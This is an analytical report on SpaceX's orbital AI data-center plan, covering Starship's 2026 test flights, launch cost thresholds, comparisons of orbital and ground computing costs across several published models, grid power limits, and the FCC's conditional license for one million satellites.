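| Flight | Date | Satellites released | Booster | Upper stage |
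|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May 22 | 20 dummies and 2 test satellites, short of orbit | Crashed into the Gulf of Mexico | Controlled splashdown |
| 13 | July 24 | 20 Starlink V3s, short of orbit | Hard splashdown | Splashed down intact |
| 14 | September 28 | 26 Starlink V3s, in orbit | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
| 15 | November 13–14 | 26 Starlink V3s, in orbit | Lost in the Gulf | Caught by the launch tower |

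Flight 13 was the first to carry real V3 satellites, but they followed the rocket back into the atmosphere and burned up as planned. Some of the booster's engines failed to restart for the landing, as Boyle (2026) reported in *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*. On Flight 14, one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early. The rocket still reached orbit, but SpaceX ended the mission after nearly two orbits instead of the planned six, according to Boyle's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (2026).

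Flight 15 was the most important flight for the orbital plan. The upper stage spent about 22 and a half hours in space, restarted an engine to leave orbit and flew back to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX lost the booster, but reports differ on how. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reported that SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too but diverted it to a splashdown offshore. Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026) said that it exploded over the Gulf.

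The catch demonstrated recovery but not full reuse, although SpaceX officials told reporters that it demonstrated Starship's full reusability, according to Inquisitr. No upper stage has flown twice. SpaceX caught three boosters in 2024 and 2025 and flew two of them again, but they were older models, and it has not yet recovered a booster of the current version.

How soon an upper stage can fly again may depend on its heat shield. After Flight 13, white streaks between the shield's tiles suggested that hot gas had got into the gaps. Astronomy's *SpaceX launches Starship test flight ‘lucky number 13’* cited an Ars Technica report that outside experts, including former NASA heat-shield researcher Dan Rasky, doubted a tiled shield could ever support fast, cheap reuse. The catch in November gave SpaceX its first chance to examine an upper stage that had returned from orbit without landing in the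 sea, so engineers can now measure how much repair the tiles need.

Starship has also carried well below its rated load. Its two orbital flights carried about 44 tons each, so its total for the year is about 88 tons, less than one full load.

SpaceX plans to fly Starship again on December 16 at the earliest. *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the new upper stage had fired all six engines in a ground test, and that a launch on that date would come 33 days after the previous one, the shortest gap so far. SpaceX was also preparing to send a booster to Florida, where it is building more launch pads. The mission should largely repeat Flight 15, with another set of Starlink satellites. In early 2027, SpaceX intends to practice moving fuel between two Starships in orbit, which it must master before it can land astronauts on the Moon.

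### One gigawatt, then a hundred a year

Musk wrote in the February merger memo, reprinted in Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026), that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts a year. Launching that much would take 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day, if each Starship carried 100 tons, and half as many if each carried 200.

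SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025, including five Starship tests. A million tons is about 450 times what it put into orbit that year, and more than 300 times the world total of about 3,000 tons in Musk's memo. The number of flights would also be higher if the satellites were heavier than Musk assumed:

| Satellite design | Kilowatts per ton | Mass for 100 gigawatts | Flights a day at 100 tons | Flights a day at 200 tons |
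|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's memo | 100 | 1.0 million tons | 27 | 14 |
| AI1's published ratio | 70 | 1.4 million tons | 39 | 20 |
| Turyshev's lightest estimate | 29 | 3.4 million tons | 93 | 47 |

Musk's memo also mentions hourly launches carrying 200 tons each. That would put 1.75 million tons a year into orbit, enough for the first two designs but not the third.

The size of the fleet would depend on how quickly SpaceX could prepare an upper stage for its next flight. At 27 launches a day, SpaceX would need about 55 upper stages if each could fly every other day, but more than 800 if each could fly only once a month. It would also need many more launch pads, and plants to make the liquid methane and oxygen that Starship burns.

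The first gigawatt is a more useful test because it could come within a few years. At AI1's implied mass of 1.7–2.1 tons per satellite, the satellites needed for a gigawatt of average computing power would weigh 14,300–17,900 tons in total. Launching them would take about 140–180 flights with full 100-ton loads, or 325–405 with the 44-ton loads carried on the latest flights.

These figures assume that the folded satellites fit in the payload bay and that Starship can carry 100 tons to the orbit they need. The 100-ton assumption may be optimistic. A rocket launched eastward gains speed from the Earth's rotation, but one heading for a dawn–dusk orbit flies nearly north or south and slightly against the rotation. From Starbase, it would have to supply about 500 meters per second more itself. SpaceX does not say which orbit its 100-ton figure is for. If the payload to a dawn–dusk orbit were a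 quarter smaller, the first gigawatt would take a third more flights.

The roughly 180 flights needed for the first gigawatt would take about six months at one launch a day, the rate Musk said SpaceX could reach around August 2027. If Starship instead flew five times in 2026 and doubled its flights every year, it would not complete 180 further flights until 2031, even if every one carried AI1s, and it would not reach 10,000 flights a year until 2037. Doubling every year would still be faster than SpaceX's recent growth, from 98 launches in 2023 to 138 in 2024 and 170 in 2025.

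Some Starship flights will be needed for other missions. Starship will have to launch the Starlink V3 satellites because Falcon rockets cannot. NASA is also paying SpaceX billions of dollars for a lunar lander and plans a docking test in Earth orbit in 2027, according to PBS's *SpaceX launches its biggest Starship mega rocket yet on test flight*. Estimates of the number of flights needed to carry fuel for one Moon landing range from six to 22.

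The government also has to allow the flights. SpaceX warned investors that Federal Aviation Administration rules do not permit Starship to return to its launch site without a waiver. The agency can delay later launches after an accident, as it did when it required an investigation of Flight 12. The November catch shows that SpaceX can get permission for a single return, but dozens of returns a day would need much more routine approval.

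### The price at which orbit could compete

Google's Suncatcher team (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) estimated that orbital data centers could start to compete on cost when launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram. They calculated that, at that price, the cost of launching a satellite, spread over its working life, would be roughly comparable to the cost of electricity for a data center on the ground.

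The same comparison works for AI1. At 2.1 tons for 120 kilowatts, each kilogram launched supports about 56 watts of computing. Launching a kilowatt at $200 per kilogram would cost about $3,600, or about $700 a year over a five-year life. Running a kilowatt continuously on the ground costs about the same per year if electricity is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Falcon 9's $2,700 per kilogram, the launch would cost about $9,600 a year. Reaching the $200 threshold would not by itself make orbit cheaper, because these figures exclude the price of the satellite.

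The Google team expected launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. They based this on a learning curve, a pattern in which price falls by a steady percentage each time the total amount produced doubles. They found that the price per kilogram on SpaceX's rockets had fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. Falcon Heavy, the cheapest of those rockets per kilogram, cost about $1,800 per kilogram. Reaching $200 from that price would take about ten doublings, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. The team estimated that SpaceX could reach $200 by about 2035 with around 180 Starship launches a year.

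The date depends heavily on where the curve starts. At 200 tons each, 180 launches a year for ten years would carry 360,000 tons. SpaceX had already launched about 7,400 tons by March 2026, so the total would double fewer than six times, and a price of $1,800 would fall only to about $500. To reach $200 by 2035, Starship would have to bring a large one-time price drop as well as the usual gradual savings.

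SpaceX argues that it can get there sooner because full reuse will bring such a drop. The learning curve is based on rockets that threw away at least one stage on every flight, so it may be a poor guide to a fully reusable one. SpaceX can also launch its own satellites at cost instead of paying the market price, and it has enough Starlink satellites to fill many flights before the first AI1 is ready. Recent progress also supports its case, since Starship went from its first orbit to its first upper-stage catch in less than seven weeks.

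This is a good argument that the mid-2030s may be too late a date for SpaceX's own launches. It gives much less support to Musk's forecast in the memo that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. In the hypothetical example above, five flights per upper stage brought the cost down to about $210 per kilogram, but only with a full 100-ton load and cheap repairs. With 44 tons, the same launch would cost about $480 per kilogram. The next important evidence will be how long SpaceX takes to fly a recovered upper stage again, and how much of the heat shield it has to replace first.

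## Orbit and ground compared on cost

Launch and electricity are only two of the costs of running AI in orbit or on the ground. A simple way to compare orbit with the ground is to add up the five-year cost of one kilowatt of AI computing in each.

### One kilowatt for five years

Chips make up most of the cost of a data center on the ground. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical leading data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computers and networking and $14 billion for everything else, or $30,000 and $14,000 per kilowatt. The building and its equipment last about 15 years, so five years of use accounts for a third of their cost, or about $4,700 per kilowatt.

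A one-kilowatt load running nonstop for five years uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,600 at 6 cents each. Cooling and other overheads add 14%, according to Epoch AI, bringing the total to $3,000. Epoch's assumptions of 8.34 cents and 71% utilization give almost the same result. Staff, maintenance and taxes add about $1,500, judging by van Berkel's figures for a one-gigawatt site.

An orbital data center's launch cost depends on its mass per kilowatt. Musk assumes 10 kg per kilowatt in his long-term plan. At that mass, launching each kilowatt would cost $27,000 at Falcon 9's price of $2,700 per kilogram, or $2,000 at $200 per kilogram. At 30 kg per kilowatt, a little below Turyshev's lightest complete satellite, it would cost $81,000 or $6,000. AI1's published figures work out to 14–18 kg per kilowatt.

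Satellites also cost "almost $1,000 a kilo right now," according to Andrew McCalip, head of research and development at Varda Space Industries, in TechCrunch's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. The table applies that price to the satellite's whole mass and adds the AI chips separately, which slightly overstates the cost because the computer is part of that mass.

Data links cost little for a chatbot. At 3 megabits a second, an AI1 would send about 500 gigabytes per kilowatt over five years, which would cost $5 at one cent per gigabyte. But moving 15 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour, an example from Turyshev's study, would cost about $5,000 per kilowatt at a similar price. The table is for chatbot work and, for simplicity, uses the same $1,500 for operations in orbit as on the ground. This favors orbit, since Nishball and colleagues estimate about $8,200 per kilowatt for a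 small fleet today.

For failures, the table uses their allowances for spare chips and lost time, which are 26% in orbit and 5% on the ground.

| Item | Same in both places? | Ground | Orbit, 10 kg at $200 | Orbit, 30 kg at $200 | Orbit, 10 kg at $2,700 | Orbit, 30 kg at $2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | Yes | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | No | $4,700 | – | – | – | – |
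| Electricity | No | $3,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Satellite at $1,000 per kg | No | – | $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Launch | No | – | $2,000 | $6,000 | $27,000 | $81,000 |
| Operations and data links | Assumed | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total before failures | | $39,200 | $43,500 | $67,500 | $68,500 | $142,500 |
| Total with failures | | $41,200 | $54,800 | $85,100 | $86,300 | $179,600 |
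| Compared with the ground | | 1 | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |

The ground total looks realistic. Epoch's separate model of yearly costs, which includes financing, gives a total of $42,500 per kilowatt over five years.

Electricity makes up only 8% of the ground cost before failures, so free power in orbit cannot save much. The extra failures in orbit waste expensive chips, adding 21% to the $31,500 cost of chips and operations. That is about $6,600, more than twice the cost of the electricity. Even if SpaceX could launch the lightest satellite for nothing, a kilowatt in orbit would still cost 27% more than on the ground. To match the ground cost, the satellite's price and the failure rate would have to fall too.

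### Published estimates

McCalip estimates that orbit costs about three times as much per megawatt as the ground. He maintains an open cost model that anyone can adjust. On July 20, 2026, it gave a five-year cost of $51.1 billion for a gigawatt in orbit and $15.9 billion for one on the ground, according to TechTarget. That is $51.1 million and $15.9 million per megawatt, a ratio of 3.2.

McCalip's ground figure is about half of Epoch's estimate for the computers alone, so the comparison must leave out the chips. Adding $30 billion for chips to each side brings the total to $81.1 billion in orbit and $45.9 billion on the ground. The ratio falls to 1.8, but orbit still costs $35 billion more.

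McCalip is more optimistic than one would expect from his ratio. He told Ars Technica that the economics were "really close" and that a company owning both SpaceX and xAI was in a good position, as quoted in Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026). TechCrunch reported that orbital data centers start to make economic sense if powerful satellites cost about half as much as current Starlink satellites.

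Brendan Burke, a research director at the Futurum Group, also leaves out the chips. In the firm's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), he puts the cost at about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. He argues that rising costs on the ground will make orbit more competitive, since Nvidia's guidance for its next systems points toward $100 per watt. But that figure presumably includes chips, which a satellite also needs. More expensive chips would add the same amount to both totals, which would lower the ratio between them but leave the $58 difference unchanged.

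Nishball and colleagues built a more detailed model around 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, which together draw 30.5 kilowatts. Buying and installing them in 2026 would cost $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground. Launch is the largest extra cost, at $1.6 million. After operating costs, spares and lost time are included, an hour of one GPU's work would cost $10.91 in orbit, 4.4 times the $2.49 it would cost on the ground.

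In the main forecast, data centers in orbit cost about 30% more than those on the ground in the early 2030s and the same around 2040. The forecast assumes that launch prices fall from $1,400–1,800 per kilogram to about $250, that radiators and solar arrays become much cheaper, and that engineers largely solve the problems of radiation and chip failure.

Wood Mackenzie (2026), an energy research firm, estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity would cost $170 billion in orbit, more than three times the cost on the ground. It attributed about 60% of the orbital cost to launch and satellites. It also calculated that the cost in orbit would have to fall by 70% to match the cost on the ground, so even free satellites and launches would not close the gap.

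The bank BNP Paribas estimated costs of more than $100 billion in orbit and about $50 billion on the ground, according to SatNews (2026). It thought orbital data centers could become viable if launch costs fell below about $300 per kilogram.

BCG, a consulting firm, compared costs over 20 years, long enough to include several generations of satellites. It estimated a total of $660–750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230–300 million on the ground. GPUs account for about half of the orbital cost and launch for about a fifth. BCG then assumed that launch costs fell by two-thirds and satellite weight by half. Orbit still cost 1.8 times as much as the ground with a 30% failure rate, and 1.5 times as much with a 10% rate. With even cheaper launches on Starship, larger satellites and a 5% failure rate, the ratio fell to 1.1.

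BCG nevertheless expects orbital data centers to take 10–15% of the AI data center market by 2040, because some customers would pay extra for them. A government, for example, might pay more to keep sensitive data off foreign networks.

Turyshev approached the question from the other direction and calculated how much a satellite can cost before it becomes more expensive than the ground infrastructure it replaces. Chips cancel out because both places need them. His condition for orbit to compete is

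(*L* + *B*) × *m* + *C*<sub>link</sub> + *C*<sub>ops</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>ground</sub>

where *L* is the launch cost per kilogram, *B* is the cost of building the satellite per kilogram and *m* is its mass per kilowatt. The other terms are the costs per kilowatt of data links, operations and ground infrastructure.

Turyshev uses $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt for the ground infrastructure. For a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt to cost no more than that, building and launching it can together cost at most $250–1,000 per kilogram, even if links and operations are free. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links and operations lowers that limit by $25 per kilogram. At McCalip's price of almost $1,000 per kilogram, the satellite alone would nearly reach the highest limit, leaving almost nothing for launch.

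That limit favors orbit because it is based on purchase prices, even though a building lasts about three times as long as a satellite. Using Epoch's figure of $14,000 for ground infrastructure, the limit is $350 per kilogram. Counting only five years of the building's life lowers it to about $117. Electricity savings would raise it by about $75.

Van Berkel's study is more favorable on launch costs. He calculated that launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, assuming $200 per kilogram and 10 kg per kilowatt, compared with $35–60 billion for a data center on the ground. But the study does not include the price of the satellites, so it cannot establish that orbit would be cheaper.

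### The more favorable models

The consulting firm Bain & Company published one of the comparisons most favorable to orbit. It estimated that a 100-megawatt satellite constellation would today cost about 50% more per kilowatt than a ground facility, and that orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s. Bain doesn't sell satellites, so it has no obvious direct stake in the result.

Bain's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a Falcon 9 launch costs about $600 per kilogram. This may be close to what SpaceX pays to launch its own satellites, but it is less than a quarter of the $2,700 that a customer pays. Bain estimates that a gigawatt would take roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, which implies about 23 kg per kilowatt. Launching each kilowatt would cost $13,800 at Bain's price and $62,100 at the customer's price. The difference is more than the five-year cost of a kilowatt on the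 ground. Even Bain thinks launch costs would have to fall to about $50–100 per kilogram for orbit to compete.

Philip Johnston, chief executive of Starcloud, expects space to become the main location for AI computing within a decade. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, he argues that launches will get cheaper while building on the ground gets more expensive. He has a direct stake, since Starcloud builds orbital data centers.

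Supporters often emphasize the price of power. *Orbital Data Centers Unlock GW-Scale AI Training* puts electricity in orbit at $0.002 per kilowatt-hour, 22 times cheaper than on the ground, which implies a ground price of $0.044. At those prices, moving to orbit would save about $1,800 in electricity over five years for each kilowatt used continuously, less than 5% of the total ground cost in the model above.

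Some critics also have commercial interests in the question. The chief executive of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers on the ground, called orbital data centers "just not economical", according to TechCrunch. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reported that Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said in November that they could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. Google has interests on both sides, since it is also developing Suncatcher. None of the detailed models supports a ratio near 100 for the total cost. The ratio is 37 even when the satellite and launch costs in the table's most expensive column are compared only with the cost of the electricity they replace.

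### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model counts.

| Estimate | Orbital cost compared with the ground today | Are chips included? | When orbit could compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCalip | 3.2 times | No | If satellites cost about half as much as Starlink's |
| Burke | 4.4 times | No | If ground costs keep rising |
| Nishball and colleagues | 4.4 times | Yes | Around 2040 |
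| Wood Mackenzie | Over 3 times | Probably | After a 70% cost reduction |
| BNP Paribas | Over 2 times | Probably | With launches below about $300 per kg |
| BCG | 2.5–3 times | Yes | Nearly, in the best case |
| Bain & Company | About 1.5 times | Probably | By the mid-2030s, with launches at $50–100 per kg |

Under the same assumptions, Nishball and colleagues' model gives orbit-to-ground cost ratios from 2.9 to 17, so supporters and critics could cite very different figures from it. Everything except the computers costs 8 times as much to buy in orbit. The ratio rises to 17 when they spread that cost over 5 years in orbit and 15 on the ground. With the computers included, the purchase price is 2.9 times as high in orbit, and the cost per hour, after accounting for failures, is 4.4 times as high.

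The models also use different launch costs for the same rocket. Bain uses $600 per kilogram for Falcon 9, BCG uses about $1,500 for current launches, and BNP Paribas gives a range of $1,500–3,600. Part of the gap is between what a launch costs SpaceX and what a customer pays. Cost estimates also vary with the assumed mass per kilowatt. Musk assumes 10 kg, BCG's figures imply 20 kg, and Turyshev estimates 34–59 kg.

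Orbital data centers would probably also cost more to finance, because investors usually want a higher return from an unproven technology. Nishball and colleagues assume a financing cost of 15% a year for orbital projects and 10.3% for ground projects. This difference alone makes the same computers about 10% more expensive to own in orbit. For $30,000 of chips, that adds $3,000, as much as the entire electricity bill in the model above. SpaceX might finance satellites more cheaply from its own profits, but its shareholders would still bear the risk.

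### When the grid has no room

These comparisons assume that a developer can get electricity on the ground. Musk's argument is strongest where it can't.

Wood Mackenzie reported that connecting to the US grid can take up to seven years and that buyers of gas turbines face long waits through 2030. Nishball and colleagues estimate that spare capacity on US grids, after allowing for a safety reserve, fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025. They expect a shortfall to begin in 2027 and reach about 40 gigawatts by 2030.

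Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by converting cryptocurrency mines that already have one, or by generating power on site with gas turbines, engines or fuel cells. Nishball and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply half of new AI data center capacity by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025. They also think total data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030.

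Construction times support this view. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some of those sites may have secured their power before construction began, so their full wait may have been longer. Still, the figure shows that not all leading developers are stuck in seven-year queues.

On-site power is more expensive, at 11–17 cents per kilowatt-hour by Nishball and colleagues' estimate. At 17 cents, five years of electricity would cost about $8,500 per kilowatt instead of $3,000. If the building and its equipment also cost $20,000 per kilowatt instead of $14,000, the ground total would rise to about $49,000, still less than the $54,800 for the cheapest orbital case. The $20,000 figure may count some of the generators twice. With a $14,000 building, electricity would have to cost about 32 cents per kilowatt-hour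 before the cheapest satellite cost less than the ground, or 90 cents for the 30 kg version.

Starting sooner is a better argument for orbit than the price of electricity. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $12–13 billion a year, or about $12,500 per kilowatt. Subtracting Epoch's yearly cost of $8,500 per kilowatt leaves the owner about $4,000. The cheapest orbital case costs $13,600 more per kilowatt than the ground over five years, so it could be worth choosing if it let a company start about three and a half years sooner. A company with chips already in a warehouse would lose nearly $12,500 per kilowatt for each year of delay, so starting little more than a year sooner could justify the extra cost.

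On Musk's latest schedule, a developer starting work in December 2026 could have satellites sooner than a grid connection that takes seven years, but probably not sooner than a data center with its own generators. SpaceX has also chosen generators, buying gas turbines for its data centers on the ground.

The argument would be stronger if AI kept growing by hundreds of gigawatts a year. Transformers, copper and skilled workers, which on-site power also needs, could then run short. Nishball and colleagues tested this in their "Elon Musk case", in which construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades while chip production keeps rising. Even then, the cost of orbit in their model approaches that of the ground only in the early 2030s. Moving to orbit would also not relieve the chip shortage they expect in the next few years.

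### What the Davos claim requires by January 2029

Musk's three-year deadline is January 22, 2029. The cost model can be used to calculate the most SpaceX could then spend per kilogram to build and launch satellites and still match the cost of data centers on the ground. The table keeps chip prices and operating costs unchanged and compares the current 26% allowance for failures with a more optimistic 10%, which would require an annual chip failure rate of about 4% and almost no lost time.

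| Ground alternative | Failure allowance in orbit | Limit at 10 kg per kilowatt | Limit at 18 kg (AI1) | Limit at 30 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid power | 26% | $120 per kg | $60 per kg | $40 per kg |
| Ordinary grid power | 10% | $590 per kg | $330 per kg | $200 per kg |
| Expensive on-site power | 26% | $740 per kg | $410 per kg | $250 per kg |
| Expensive on-site power | 10% | $1,310 per kg | $730 per kg | $440 per kg |

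Orbit could most easily match ground on cost when the comparison is with expensive on-site power. An AI1 at 18 kg per kilowatt could just match it if launches cost $200 per kilogram, the satellite cost $500 per kilogram and failures added only 10%. Launch prices would have to fall to about one-thirteenth of what Falcon 9 customers pay, and the satellite would have to cost half of McCalip's price. Google's researchers did not expect launches at $200 per kilogram until the mid-2030s, though SpaceX could reach that cost sooner for its own satellites.

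But Musk said space would be the lowest-cost place for AI, so it has to beat even the cheapest sites on the ground. To match ordinary grid power, the same AI1 could cost at most $330 per kilogram to build and launch. If launch costs $200 per kilogram, that leaves $130 for the satellite, about an eighth of today's price. At 10 kg per kilowatt, SpaceX could spend $390 per kilogram on building the satellite, but AI1's mass would have to fall by nearly half with no loss of power.

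SpaceX would also need enough satellites to spread its fixed costs, financing about as cheap as for a data center on the ground, and customers whose work needs little data. If the first launches happen in the third quarter of 2027, SpaceX will have about 16 to 19 months to do all this before the deadline.

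## The license for one million satellites

SpaceX needs a license from the FCC to operate its data-center satellites. On November 25, 2026, ten months after applying, it received a conditional license for up to one million of them.

### What the FCC decides

The FCC's main task is to keep radio users from interfering with one another. It decides which frequencies a satellite operator can use and how the operator must protect other users. It also sets deadlines for launching satellites, because a company could otherwise claim frequencies for a system it never built. Applicants must explain how they will avoid collisions and dispose of old satellites.

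Some lawmakers think the FCC is regulating too much beyond radio. Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in March that Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, had written to the FCC about its proposed licensing rules. They argued that the parts on space safety fell outside the FCC's mandate, particularly after a 2024 Supreme Court decision that limited what agencies can do without clear authority from Congress. Akin later reported that the FCC voted 3–0 on July 22 to adopt a new licensing framework anyway. If a court sided with the lawmakers, the FCC might find it harder to enforce its conditions on debris.

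The FCC says that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). SpaceX had argued for this position in March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). It said that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions, does not cover operations in space, and that other agencies already review launches. On September 30, the FCC exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, according to *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026).

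The American Astronomical Society replied that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The society is right that US regulation has this gap, but the FCC lacks the power to fill it, and only Congress can grant that power.

### What SpaceX asked for

In its January 30 application, SpaceX called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy of its star. The satellites would fly at altitudes of 500–2,000 km, some in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator.

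For the backup radio links, SpaceX asked to use part of the Ka-band, a range of frequencies common in satellite communications, on a "non-interference, unprotected basis". This means SpaceX would have to avoid disrupting other users and could not complain if they disrupted its signals.

The FCC's public notice lists four rules that SpaceX wanted the agency to waive:

- The FCC normally considers applications for the same frequencies together in a "processing round", which gives rivals a chance to apply. SpaceX wanted a decision on its application alone.
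- Operators must launch their satellites by set deadlines, called milestones. SpaceX wanted none.
- Operators must post a surety bond, a financial guarantee that they can lose if they miss the deadlines. SpaceX wanted an exemption.
- Applicants must describe their radio beams and orbital planes on a technical form. SpaceX wanted to leave out some of the details.

SpaceX argued that it could not hoard frequencies because it was not asking for exclusive use of any. This is a reasonable argument for skipping the processing round but a weaker one against the deadlines, since a license for a million satellites could affect other companies' plans even without exclusive frequencies.

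### The layout SpaceX described in March

In its March filing, SpaceX gave a "representative" layout with 998,240 satellites in four groups. A shell is a layer of orbits at nearly the same altitude, and a plane is a ring of satellites following one another around the Earth.

| Altitude | Tilt to the equator | Shells | Planes per shell | Satellites per plane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | 29.32–30.5° | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
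| 707–744 km | 97.13–98.22° | 22 | 1 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | 29.36–30.5° | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | 99.36–99.45° | 22 | 1 | 11,539 | 253,858 |

The sun-synchronous shells have only one plane each because the satellites have to stay close to the line between day and night. Each plane would be a ring of more than 11,000 satellites about 4 km apart, and a satellite would pass any fixed point on the ring roughly twice a second. SpaceX would stack 22 of these rings in a band about 37 km thick. The 97.13-degree figure is probably an error, since an orbit at that altitude needs a tilt of at least 98.2 degrees to be sun-synchronous.

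The 30-degree shells would contain half of the constellation. The satellites in each ring would be about 135 km apart, but 30 rings would cross one another. An AI1 in these shells would spend about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow, so SpaceX's phrase "near-constant solar power" describes only the other half of the constellation. The higher sun-synchronous group would get the most sunlight, with no more than about 13 minutes of shadow per orbit, compared with 21 at 600 km.

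The layout was provisional. SpaceX said it would analyze collision risks in detail once the design had matured and the company had chosen the altitudes. NASA had asked for the orbits and the deployment schedule so it could plan its own launches around the satellites.

### The objections from Amazon, Viasat and Blue Origin

Amazon, which is building the Amazon Leo satellite internet network, and Viasat, a satellite internet company, petitioned the FCC to deny the application. Blue Origin filed comments. All three compete with SpaceX. This section relies on SpaceX's rebuttal for its account of their arguments.

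Amazon argued that the application was speculative, because SpaceX was unlikely to build the system, and that it was also anticompetitive. SpaceX called these arguments contradictory, but they could both be true, because a constellation that is never built can still discourage a rival from investing in the same orbits. SpaceX also replied that Amazon had missed its own launch deadline, but that isn't evidence that SpaceX will launch a million satellites.

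The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had made the same criticism of Amazon on X on March 11, five days after the petitions arrived. He wrote that Amazon would miss its deadline by about 1,000 satellites and should focus on that instead of filing petitions against other companies. The application was still pending when he posted this, so opponents could fairly wonder how open he was to their case.

Amazon had until July 30, 2026, to launch 1,616 satellites. In June the FCC waived that deadline but took away Amazon's priority in using its frequencies until March 2028, according to *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX opposed the extension, although it was asking for its own data centers to be exempt from deadlines. SpaceX could reply that Amazon had a protected claim to frequencies and Starmind would not, but then the FCC could not punish a delay to Starmind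 by taking away its priority.

Viasat's main technical objection was radio interference. SpaceX said Viasat had wrongly assumed that every satellite would transmit in the Ka-band all the time, when each would do so only to fix a problem with its lasers. Wireless internet providers worried about ground-based microwave links that use the same frequencies. SpaceX answered that its signals would stay within the power limits that protect such links, and that the links still in the band have licenses or applications dating from June 2000 or earlier. The interference objection is weak if SpaceX limits its Ka-band transmissions as promised, which the FCC later made a condition of the license.

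The dispute over crowding is harder to settle. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its system would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. It calculated this by drawing a tube 1 km wide around each of the 1,544 orbital planes and adding up the volumes. The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage is a poor measure of competition because most of that space is less useful. A rival that wants constant sunlight also needs orbits close to the line between day and night, and going higher to avoid SpaceX would expose its chips to more radiation.

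Blue Origin accepted that several operators could share low Earth orbit, and asked the FCC to state on SpaceX's license that the company had no right to particular orbital shells. SpaceX called this a truism, said it had never claimed exclusive access, and objected that the statement would appear only on its own license.

### What the FCC granted and deferred

The FCC granted part of the application and deferred the rest. Its order, DA 26-1273, allows up to one million satellites at altitudes of 500–1,002 km, about a third of the range SpaceX had requested. FCC staff issued the order under delegated authority (the "DA" in its number), without a vote of the commissioners. Opponents can ask the commissioners to review it.

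The satellites may transmit to the ground at 18.8–19.3 GHz and receive signals from it at 28.6–29.1 GHz, but only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX must coordinate with other satellite operators in those bands and immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working.

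SpaceX did not get its exemption from deadlines. The table shows how many satellites it must have in operation by each deadline, and the average number it would have to add each year after the previous deadline to reach that total.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average added per year |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | – |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
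| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

The deadlines fall 7, 9, 12 and 14 years after the order. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use between countries, uses the same intervals for large constellations. The deadlines are generous compared with those in Amazon's license, which required half of its satellites to be deployed within six years.

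The main question the FCC deferred is whether to exempt some of SpaceX's satellites from its disposal rule. Under that rule, adopted in 2022, a satellite in low Earth orbit must come down within five years of finishing its work. SpaceX wanted the exemption so that it could dispose of those satellites in ways other than burning them up in the atmosphere.

This matters most at high altitudes, where the air is too thin to bring a dead satellite down quickly. SpaceX could dispose of a working satellite at 1,000 km by lowering one end of its orbit to about 300 km, where drag would soon pull it down. That takes a change in velocity of about 185 meters per second, well above the minimum of 50 that SpaceX has promised to hold in reserve. Satellites in high orbits would therefore need more propellant or another way to leave those orbits.

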